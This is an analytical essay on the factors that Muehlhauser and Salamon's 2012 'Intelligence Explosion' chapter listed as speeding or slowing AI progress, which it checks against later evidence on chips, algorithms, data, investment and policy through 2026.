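# Factors That Speed or Slow AI Progress in Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 Paper

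## The 2012 paper and its eleven factors

"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" is a 2012 essay by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon about when people might build a machine as intelligent as a human, and what would follow if they did. Eden, Moor and colleagues included it as a chapter in their Springer collection, *Singularity Hypotheses*, alongside essays by skeptics who think nothing like this will happen. Muehlhauser and Salamon both worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

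Muehlhauser and Salamon defend three claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance people will create human-level AI before 2100. The second is that, if they do, there is a good chance vastly superhuman AI will follow through an "intelligence explosion", in which human-level AI leads fairly quickly to systems far more capable than all of humanity. The third is that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. The factors that speed or slow AI are part of the argument for the first claim.

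Muehlhauser and Salamon use "AI" to mean a system that matches or exceeds human intelligence in virtually all domains of interest. They define intelligence as an agent's power to achieve its goals across many domains, divided by the resources it uses. IBM's Watson, the program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, falls well short of this standard, since it would be helpless if dropped in a pond or asked to do original science. Muehlhauser and Salamon describe two broad routes to AI. Whole brain emulation means copying the structure of a human brain into a computer in enough detail to reproduce human thought. Engineers could in principle do this without understanding how intelligence works, because evolution has already produced the software. "De novo" AI means writing the software from scratch, whether with hand-coded symbols, probability theory or neural networks of the kind behind today's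 chatbots.

### Six methods that fell short

Muehlhauser and Salamon turned to a list of factors only after trying other approaches. They first warned readers not to trust their intuitions about when AI would arrive. Weather forecasters and successful professional gamblers give good probability estimates, but nearly everyone else is overconfident, including other professional forecasters. People can't avoid guessing, though, because their choices depend on assumptions about the date. Someone who declines to fund research on AI safety, for example, is acting as if AI were far off. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore went through six ways of estimating the date.

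Asking experts is an obvious but unreliable way to predict when AI will arrive. Their predictions are often little better than laypeople's, formal methods of polling them have a poor record over long horizons, and by 2012 nobody had shown that prediction markets work for technology. Few if any experts then expected AI within five years, and many expected it by 2050 or 2100.

Extrapolating from hardware has a different problem, which is that a fast enough computer is no use without the right program. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who based his 1993 forecast on hardware trends, conceded this ten years later. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought the method more promising for whole brain emulation, where the program already exists in the brain. Even there, the forecast depends on how detailed the copy must be, because a model at the level of proteins would take far more computing than a model of neurons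 and their connections.

A forecaster could also look at how long people have been trying to build AI. More than fifty years had passed without success since the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. That is strong evidence against AI in the next minute and good evidence against AI in the next year, but it is far from conclusive about the next few decades. Muehlhauser and Salamon turned this intuition into a toy calculation with a weighted coin, which they offered only as a starting point to be adjusted using other evidence.

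It is hard to track progress directly by measuring the share of human abilities that software can match, because nobody knows how to divide up human abilities or how much each one matters. Nobody knows the shape of the curve either. A parent who extrapolated from an infant's progress in calculus might expect mastery around the year 3000, but the child then learns it in a spurt at 17.

Evolution produced intelligence without any intelligence guiding it, which puts a rough ceiling on how difficult creating intelligence can be. But only creatures that evolved intelligence can ask how hard it was to evolve, so the fact that it happened on Earth is weaker evidence than it seems. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

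The last method measures progress per unit of research effort instead of per year. A man who digs 100 meters of a 10-kilometer ditch in a day would finish in 100 days at that rate, but he would finish sooner if 20 more diggers joined him and everyone got a backhoe. Muehlhauser and Salamon raised no specific objection to this method, but they wrote that nobody had yet found a demonstrably reliable way to forecast technology over the long term, and that until someone did, people should be especially cautious about AI timelines.

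### The list

Muehlhauser and Salamon's "final approach" was to list factors that might slow AI progress or speed it up. They named four "speed bumps" and seven "accelerators". Two of the eleven factors involve Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.

| Kind | Factor | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Speed bump | An end to Moore's law | The long exponential rise in computing power gives out |
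| Speed bump | Depletion of low-hanging fruit | Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and each later one takes more effort |
| Speed bump | Societal collapse | A political, economic, technological or natural disaster halts science |
| Speed bump | Disinclination | People choose not to build AI, or stop others from building it |
| Accelerator | More hardware | Cheaper computing runs existing methods faster and allows more experiments |
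| Accelerator | Better algorithms | Mathematical insight cuts the computation a task needs |
| Accelerator | Massive datasets | Programs improve because they have far more examples to learn from |
| Accelerator | Progress in psychology and neuroscience | AI researchers borrow methods that the brain uses |
| Accelerator | Accelerated science | More scientists, with better tools, make discoveries faster |
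| Accelerator | Economic incentive | Employers want machines that are cheaper and more reliable than workers |
| Accelerator | First-mover incentives | Governments and companies race to get AI before their rivals |

The list takes up about three pages. Muehlhauser and Salamon introduced the speed bumps with "for example", so they did not mean them as a complete list. They gave no entry a weight or a probability. The closest they came to a ranking was reporting that the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter both considered disinclination the most likely speed bump.

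Several of the factors also overlap. "An end to Moore's law" and "more hardware" both concern how much computing power researchers will have, while scarcer discoveries and faster science have opposite effects on how quickly useful ideas arrive. So it would be a mistake to conclude that AI is coming soon just because the list has seven accelerators and four speed bumps.

### The verdict

Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that any prediction must have "wide error bars". They thought it misguided to be 90% confident that AI will succeed in the coming century, given the speed bumps and the history of confident predictions that failed. (Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years.) They thought it equally wrong to be 90% confident that AI will *not* arrive before the century ends, because researchers had already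 made many difficult breakthroughs, factors such as "automated science and first-mover incentives" might speed things up, and whole brain emulation seemed possible and easier to predict than AI built from scratch. They therefore saw "a significant probability that AI will be created this century". They believed this claim was reasonable but "not scientific", because technological forecasting was not advanced enough to make it so.

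Taken literally, this verdict excludes very little. Readers who put the chance at 15% and at 85% could both accept it. It is also only loosely connected to the list, since it mentions the speed bumps only as a group and names just two accelerators, one of which does not quite match its entry. Under "accelerated science", Muehlhauser and Salamon discuss a growing research workforce, new instruments, drugs that sharpen thinking, direct links between brains and databases, and online collaboration, but not machines that do the science themselves.

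The breakthroughs they had in mind were theoretical. One was AIXI, Hutter's mathematical definition of an optimal learning agent. No computer can run AIXI in full, but a cut-down version had learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man. The other was Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change would help. Neither design underlies the leading systems of 2026. MIRI's edition of the chapter omits the passage on both.

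Readers had noticed the gap between the list of factors and the conclusion before the book came out. In 2011 Muehlhauser began posting drafts for comment on the web forum LessWrong. One person who replied to *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* had never read an article about AI before, and could not see how the "significant probability" followed from the pages leading up to it. This reader asked which hard tests AI had passed, and whether those were the accelerators. Another commenter wanted a probability density function, a curve that shows how the chance of AI's arrival is spread over the years. Muehlhauser and Salamon did not supply one, but they revised smaller things between the drafts and the book. In an early version, the extra ditch diggers took amphetamines, while in the book they drive backhoes. The early version also treated "global totalitarianism" as a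 separate speed bump, while the book gives it as one example of how disinclination might win out.

### The Uncertain Future

Salamon had already helped to build a program for drawing that curve. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) introduced The Uncertain Future, a Singularity Institute web application that turned a visitor's beliefs about technology into an AI timeline. According to the project notes, the team wrote most of it in the summer of 2008 and announced its release on December 12, 2009.

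Rayhawk and colleagues were reacting against futurism as storytelling. The best-known futurists each described one future, and psychologists had found that people, including experts, put too much faith in scenarios they can easily picture. The team wanted users to break the question into parts and give a probability distribution for each part (a spread of likelihoods over the possible values), which the computer would then combine. Many users then discovered that their own estimates gave less than half of the total probability to the future they had thought of as the main one.

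The start page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, divided the topic into four questions. Is human-level AI possible in principle? If so, how long will it take under business as usual? What if a nuclear war or other catastrophe interrupts the research? What if "brain-boosting" methods speed it up?

For AI copied from the brain, the rule was a plain multiplication, which the team set out in a technical note, *A5 Math*:

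P(AI in a given year) = P(AI is possible) × P(enough hardware by then) × P(enough neuroscience by then)

Take a visitor who gave 90% to AI being possible at all, 50% to the hardware being sufficient by 2030 and 20% to the neuroscience being ready by 2030. The answer for 2030 would be 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9%. The visitor did not enter the hardware figure directly, however. The program worked it out by asking how likely it was that

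computing power per dollar × dollars available to the best-funded project > computing power needed

and this is where the end of Moore's law came in. The visitor's guess at the year when the law would stop, with its margin of error, fixed a ceiling that computing power per dollar approached gradually.

The Uncertain Future then adjusted the result for catastrophe and brain-boosting. The team explained in *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above* that the program treated nuclear war and other catastrophes as independent risks. If one had a 10% chance of halting science by some year and the other had a 5% chance, the combined chance would be 14.5%, slightly less than the sum because both might happen. For brain-boosting, the program shortened the wait for AI by a range of possible speed-up factors, "as though time were running faster".

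The Uncertain Future put numbers on factors that could speed or slow AI progress. Its team admitted in the project's *Frequently Asked Questions* that the program treated a user's uncertainties as independent when they are not. Someone who is too optimistic about one technology is probably too optimistic about the rest, and in that case the program gave too little weight both to very early AI and to long stagnation. The brain-copying model also assumed that somebody will build AI if it is possible and the hardware and knowledge exist, so it did not account for people deciding not to.

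The 2012 list seems to derive from this tool, though Muehlhauser and Salamon did not present it that way. It kept Moore's law, catastrophe and neuroscience, but reduced brain-boosting to a footnote and a few words under accelerated science. The chapter cites the tool only as a source on embryo selection, one of the boosting methods. The list also made two good additions, disinclination and the race to be first, and dropped the tool's arithmetic.

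Muehlhauser and Salamon did not explain why they dropped it. Given what they wrote about overconfidence, they may have doubted that readers' made-up probabilities justified such an elaborate method. But the tool's makers had claimed that estimating piece by piece helps even when people guess badly, because two people who disagree about the date can find out which piece they disagree about. With the 2012 list, they can argue over every factor and still not know how much any of them should change the estimated date.

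### Hanson's objection

In a commentary printed directly after the chapter, the economist Robin Hanson argued that the timing and likelihood of AI are mostly irrelevant to what worries Muehlhauser and Salamon. He observed that humanity's power has grown throughout history, that the growth has sped up, and that values have changed faster whenever power grew faster. If that continues, people will increasingly share their lifetimes with descendants who are stronger than they are and want different things. In Hanson's view, it hardly matters whether those descendants are machines or "biological meat". Parents have always faced a version of this problem, and have tried with modest success to pass on their values.

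Hanson had already made a similar case against Chalmers, and Muehlhauser and Salamon answered that earlier version in a footnote. They offered one reason to think the machine case is different: a transfer of power to superintelligent machines could drive the entire human species extinct, not only particular groups of people.

The footnote is a fair answer on how much is at stake, but it does not show that the date matters. A better argument for that starts from the remedy, which Hanson attacked as "value totalitarianism". Muehlhauser and Salamon want progress on capable machines to slow down until somebody has worked out how to give such machines stable and desirable goals. Hanson doubted that this was feasible and disliked the concentration of power it would take, but he agreed that it deserved consideration. The date matters to anyone considering it, because they have to ask how many years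 are left for the work and whether to fund it now or leave it to the next generation.

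## Evidence from technical trends: chips, algorithms, data and brain science

Five of the eleven factors concern technical trends: an end to Moore's law, more hardware, better algorithms, massive datasets, and progress in psychology and neuroscience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names computing power, algorithms and data as inputs that drive progress in the most capable systems. Muehlhauser and Salamon listed all three in 2012, along with brain science, which is not on the 2026 list.

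### Chips

In their 2012 paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon list hardware among both the factors that could speed AI progress and those that could slow it. They thought the exponential rise in computing power might soon end, which would slow AI compared with a world where the rise continued. But even with slower growth, they expected chips to be far more powerful in a few decades than they were in 2012, so hardware would still advance AI, though how much was uncertain.

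Muehlhauser and Salamon explained how more computing leads to better AI by quoting a 2010 passage by Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg, which describes five routes. Existing "brute force" methods run faster. Where no such method exists, researchers have a reason to write one. Researchers can run more experiments to test many designs and settings. Computers can produce and process bigger datasets. The computing industry also expands, so more people work on the problem.

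Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip, but AI developers care about how much calculation a dollar buys. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that this amount has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. Denser chips explain only part of the gain. Designers also improved the layout of chips and made them calculate with shorter numbers, since halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. Common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so there is little room to reduce precision further.

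So the speed bump has not stopped progress in chips, but cheaper chips explain little of the growth in the computation used to train AI since 2012. Epoch AI estimates that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom that year, took about 5 × 10^17 calculations to train. It puts Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26, a billion times more. If the number of calculations a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years, computing would become only about 35 times cheaper over the same 13 years.

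The rest came mostly from buying more chips and running them for longer. In a breakdown of the growth since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips in a large training run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53, and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Because these factors multiply, their shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, where more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for just over a quarter.

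Cost data point to a similar answer. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. A dollar therefore bought about 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before, and higher spending accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

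The 2012 list has two entries for hardware but none for the size of a project's budget, although its entries on economic incentives and the race to be first help explain who pays. The Uncertain Future had multiplied computing power per dollar by the dollars available to the best-funded project, and the budget turned out to matter more. Anyone who relied only on Moore's law would have badly underestimated how much computing power AI developers would use by 2026.

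One limit on growth that depends on spending is how long training runs can usefully last. Chips and methods improve so fast that a developer who starts a very long run may do better to wait and start a shorter one later. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that developers will reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. After that, a third of the historical growth disappears unless developers make up for it with even more chips.

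Each of those chips draws about 1,000 watts, and the largest data centers are approaching a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes. Computation per watt has improved at about the same rate as computation per dollar. A dollar's worth of chips therefore draws about as much power as before, and power demand rises along with spending.

Memory is scarce too. AI chips need a fast type called high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from three companies. Epoch AI thinks its supply was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025. An executive at Micron, one of the three, called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" he had seen in 25 years.

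The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year forever if chip supply grows only 2.5-fold, because the largest training runs would eventually need every available chip. Epoch AI still expects the main trends to last through 2030. If they do, the largest models of 2030 could use about 3,000 times as much training compute as those at the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

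### Algorithms

Muehlhauser and Salamon used chess as their example of algorithmic progress. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue matched the world champion Garry Kasparov using about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. In 2003, a program called Deep Junior did so with 0.015 trillion. This hundredfold gain in efficiency over six years means that the computing needed to play at this level halved about every 11 months. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have produced only an eightfold gain over the same period.

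The chess example shows that software can improve faster than hardware, but not how often this happens. It compares two programs at one game with fixed rules, which programmers had already been working on for half a century. The comparison is also rough, because Deep Blue's "instructions per second" figure is a conversion from the work of custom-built chess chips, and because Deep Blue beat Kasparov while Deep Junior only drew with him. Chess programmers were also reducing the computation needed to play, whereas most recent research on AI efficiency is about the computation needed for training.

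Researchers now have hundreds of models to compare, and they usually estimate how much training compute models from different years needed to reach the same level of performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports two such estimates, one for image classifiers and one for language models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) is closer to the chess case, since it starts from the cost of running a model. The price of a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, and better algorithms account for about threefold of that. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho gives a higher guess that also covers the later stages of training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, where Muehlhauser and Salamon used to work, gives a still higher estimate.

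| Comparison | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, 1997–2003 | 2.2× | none given | 2012 chapter |
| Training image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4–8× | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
| Training 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
| Running language models | about 3× | none given | *The Price of Progress* |
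| All training, best guess | about 10× | 2–50× | Epoch AI |
| Cheapest model to reach each capability level | not a single figure | 16–60× | MIRI |

The chess figure is at the low end of the table but broadly consistent with the other rows. That consistency is partly luck, and the other estimates are also uncertain. Ho collected the published estimates for language models and found that their error bars ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some individual trend lines imply gains of 30,000-fold. Ho, who helped produce some of this evidence, called it "pretty shoddy".

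He also found the high estimates hard to reconcile with the designs of actual models. GPT-2 came out in 2019 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. A tenfold gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3's design about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two designs don't look very different.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed one innovation at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the innovations they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, an older type of network, but the model that combined them was only 7.9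 times as efficient.

Most of the rest seems to depend on size. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, at a range of scales. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that switching to an early form of the transformer gave a gain of about 350-fold. Training on more text for a given size of model gave a further 3.7-fold gain. These two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

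On this account, much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas is one idea from 2017, the transformer, which yields larger gains as developers spend more on computing. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the starting point. The efficiency of recent models appears to grow 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but the gain over ordinary transformers is a one-off doubling. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

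This makes chess a misleading example, though Muehlhauser and Salamon could not have known that. Deep Junior's programmers got the same result with far less hardware, whereas the biggest gains in language models have gone to developers who used far more.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. The networks in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent much less time learning to train large LSTMs well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that researchers may have developed methods that favor large scale because computing budgets were growing, which would be an example of Shulman and Sandberg's second route. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that suit small budgets.

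Researchers might struggle to find better algorithms without more computing, though. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviewed past advances and concluded that the largest ones took a lot of computing to develop and validate. This fits the third route, in which more computing allows more experiments. A forecaster can't simply add up the effects of more hardware and better algorithms, because a halt in the growth of computing would probably slow progress in algorithms too.

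### Data

Citing three researchers at Google, Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that the greatest leaps in speech recognition and translation had come from huge collections of words people had already transcribed or translated, rather than from faster hardware or cleverer hand-written rules. The reasoning is that a program can learn a task from enough examples of humans doing it, and people routinely transcribe and translate for their own purposes.

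This has held up well, and data may even explain some of the progress that researchers credit to algorithms. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that combined the public model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year. Better data cut the computing needed for a given score twelvefold, while better designs cut it only 3.7-fold. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 dataset drew on the whole web and used a program trained to pick out the useful pages.

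This is mostly compatible with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, even though they gave most of the credit to a change of design. The podcast's comparison begins in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the biggest change of design. The podcast's models were also small, and small models gain the most from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste on low-quality data. According to the podcast, better designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a test on small models can't measure.

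For the future supply of data, Muehlhauser and Salamon relied on Kryder's law, which they gave as a doubling of the density of magnetic disk storage about every 18 months. They added that several technologies might do even better. (The 2005 article they cited, Scientific American's *Kryder's Law*, opens with 18 months as the doubling time for *processors*, which it calls "a snail's pace" next to disks.)

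Growth in disk density had already slowed by the time the chapter came out. DSHR (2026), a blog about digital storage, dates the slowdown to about 2010 and puts growth since then at around 11% a year. Lauhoff (2026), in an IBM presentation to the Library of Congress, gives the same rate. At that rate, density doubles in a little under seven years. It grew about fivefold between 2010 and 2025, whereas Kryder's law would have meant a thousandfold increase. Flash memory improved faster, at about 30% a year, or half the rate needed to double every 18 months.

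This was probably the clearest miss among the chapter's technical forecasts, but it hardly mattered because storage was never the problem for language models. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good human-written text. At four characters per token, that is about 1,200 terabytes. Lauhoff puts the 2025 price of disk storage at about $15 a terabyte, so all of it would fit on less than $20,000 worth of hard disks. Video and other media take up far more room.

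The text itself was in limited supply. The same estimate suggests developers will run out of it between 2026 and 2032, and the shortage may already be having an effect. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that limited internet text made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been. The overall pace kept up because developers also trained models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Developers also pay experts for new examples. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from.

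Muehlhauser and Salamon were right to list "massive datasets" as an accelerator, but they assumed that supply would not be a problem and did not include running out of data as a speed bump. Forethought expects a further slowdown once models outperform the best human experts, since nobody will then have better examples to sell. Developers would have to make those examples from scratch, which is possible but harder.

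### Brain science

Muehlhauser and Salamon gave two examples of AI borrowing from the study of minds and brains. Neural networks came from neuroscience, and reinforcement learning drew inspiration from behaviorist psychology, which studied how animals learn from reward and punishment. They also reported that experts expected this borrowing to continue and perhaps speed up.

One could argue that brain science underlies everything else in this section, and that no other field outside computing has made a comparable contribution. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks, and according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, much of the progress of the past two years came from reinforcement learning.

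But both ideas were decades old in 2012, and the claim was about *new* insights, which are hard to find in the record. The changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested or reviewed include ways of telling a model where each word stands in a sentence, ways of keeping its internal numbers in a sensible range, better procedures for adjusting its parameters, and "mixture of experts" designs that use only part of the network at a time. These are engineering improvements whose value shows up in computer experiments, and none depended on a new discovery about the brain. The researchers' list leaves out reinforcement learning and most work after 2023, and it is hard to trace where an idea came from, so it may miss a few contributions from neuroscience. Even so, neuroscience has supplied few new insights for a field whose progress experts expected to accelerate.

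The strongest argument that neuroscience will contribute to future AI progress is that people learn new skills from far fewer examples than AI systems need. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that developers have made much progress on this in recent years, and thinks they have mostly widened and improved the data instead. Neuroscientists might work out how the brain learns from so few examples. But Forethought expects AI systems doing AI research to find a better learning method themselves by running experiments inside a data center, so neuroscientists might be too late.

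Whole brain emulation requires neuroscience. Under The Uncertain Future's multiplication rule, a low estimate would stay low even with a billionfold increase in computing if brain science had not kept up.

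## Evidence from what companies, governments and the public have done

Training compute grew mainly because AI developers spent more, so the reasons for that spending partly explain recent progress. Muehlhauser and Salamon listed two such reasons, economic incentive and first-mover incentives. They also listed two things that could override them, disinclination and societal collapse. In 2012 there was almost nothing to measure yet, so they supported all four with arguments.

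### Economic incentive

Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that as programs approach human performance at more tasks, employers will want to replace workers with machines that are cheaper and more reliable. That demand brings in money for more research and chips.

Investment in AI has grown sharply. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are among the buyers. The blogger Charles Fitzgerald, who adds up these four companies' capital spending every quarter, put their total for the third quarter at over $210 billion in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). That is 84% more than a year earlier and more than four-fifths of what they spent in all of 2024. The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in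 all of 2026.

These figures overlap, because some of NVIDIA's revenue is the big companies' spending. They also don't show how much customers pay for AI. Cloud computing sales are a closer measure. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and that revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, grew 48%. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. But companies rent cloud computers for many purposes, and an AI system running on one may help a worker instead of replacing them. The evidence that AI attracts money is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it does so by replacing workers.

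Companies are also doing some of this spending before it brings in a profit. Meta told investors that its AI, Muse, is very expensive to run, and that it should become profitable once it is ten times as efficient and sales have grown.

Spending can't keep growing like this indefinitely. Fitzgerald found that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left from their operations after capital spending, was about $62 billion over twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. He thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, at least $260 billion more than in 2026. That increase is over four times their free cash flow. Growth in their other businesses may cover part of the difference, but they would probably have to borrow much of the rest.

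Investors became nervous that autumn. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell almost 13% on October 29, the worst trading day in its history, despite the boom in its cloud business. One fear, Chittum reported, was that AI would take business from Google's search engine, which helps pay for the AI. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, November 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) described worries about financing and returns, and about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the construction of data centers. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026).

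Share prices have fallen, but spending has not yet. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that, twelve days after the Nasdaq's drop, NVIDIA forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter. Google alone had signed commitments for $924 billion of future purchases, so it could not stop quickly. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the analysts TrendForce that nine American and Chinese cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. Even on that forecast, growth slows from 106% to 60%.

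A weaker incentive would therefore probably show up first as slower growth in budgets, and so in training compute.

### First-mover incentives

Muehlhauser and Salamon expected companies and governments to race once AI looked within reach. Whoever built it first might become more powerful than the existing superpowers, and the losers might end up with nothing, so anyone who held back alone would be at a disadvantage. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, predicted that if the United States stopped developing AI and other advanced technologies, China and Russia would see "a fantastic economic and political opportunity" rather than an example to follow. Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent AI. They thought it would not, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

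Companies have behaved much as this argument predicts. Between January and October 2026, Fitzgerald's four companies all raised their spending plans for the year. Amazon increased its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Meta increased the low end of its range from $115 billion to $135 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in".

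However, it is hard to tell a race from an ordinary boom, because a company with more demand than its computers could meet would also raise its spending. The best sign of a race is that Amazon, Google and Meta kept spending after their quarterly free cash flow had turned negative. But Fitzgerald counted mentions of "superintelligence" in each company's results and found none for Amazon or Google. Their executives talked to investors about cloud customers rather than world power. They might have done so whatever their ambitions, but profit and fear of losing customers are enough to explain what these companies did.

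The rivalry between the United States and China fits the 2012 argument better, since governments care about power as well as profit. The race is close by some measures. Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap in spending is much wider. TrendForce's total covers nine companies, four of them Chinese (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). Subtracting the four American giants' own spending plans from that total leaves less than $240 billion for the four Chinese companies and Oracle together. This suggests that the Chinese companies spend less than a third as much as the American giants, though the comparison is rough because the two sources may count spending differently.

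The US government is trying to widen the gap with Chinese AI developers. These developers had been using NVIDIA chips in data centers outside China, so they didn't have to import them. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

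Competition to build AI first can therefore slow some of the competitors. Muehlhauser and Salamon listed first-mover incentives only as an accelerator, but a government that wants to win can spend more, obstruct its rival, or do both. The effect of obstruction on the AI timeline is less obvious than its effect on Moonshot, because the timeline depends on whoever reaches human-level AI first. If that is an American company, slowing a Chinese one changes the date only indirectly, for example if American companies feel safe enough to take more care or China puts more money into making its own chips.

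### Disinclination

Muehlhauser and Salamon cited Chalmers and Hutter for the view that disinclination is the most likely speed bump, but both men's writings support a weaker claim.

Chalmers arrived at his ranking partly by setting other obstacles aside. He reasoned that once people are able to build AI, only a lack of will or bad circumstances, such as disasters and shortages, could stop them. He could not rule out a global war, but he thought there would be enough energy for many generations of machines. A lack of will seemed more likely to him. Most people might turn against AI as it came closer, or governments might block it with laws, money or military force. Even so, he doubted that prevention could work forever and thought it "far from obvious" that anything would get in the way. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, so even the obstacle he thought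 most likely had less than an even chance of delaying it until then.

Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) called disinclination "the most (but not very) likely defeater of a singularity". Muehlhauser and Salamon left out the words in parentheses. Hutter also wrote that he essentially agreed with everything in Chalmers's article, so their views are hardly independent. He thought it politically very difficult to resist technology or market forces, citing the slow-moving debate on climate change as an example. The rest of his paper assumes that nothing will stop AI.

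Both were also ranking obstacles to a *singularity*, here meaning an intelligence explosion, but Muehlhauser and Salamon applied the ranking to human-level AI. People could easily want machines as capable as themselves and refuse to build more capable ones. Disinclination would then stop the explosion without delaying human-level AI.

The same problem affects the "Nanny AI", the first of the chapter's two examples of how disinclination might win. Goertzel describes it as a machine connected to worldwide surveillance systems and a large force of robots, with instructions to prevent dangerous technologies and to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would give people time to work out what kind of superintelligence they want. The abstract of the article that Muehlhauser and Salamon cite, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, likewise presents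 the machine as a way to delay or forestall a singularity. But the Nanny AI would itself be somewhat more intelligent than humans, so it can't delay human-level AI, which anyone able to build it would already have.

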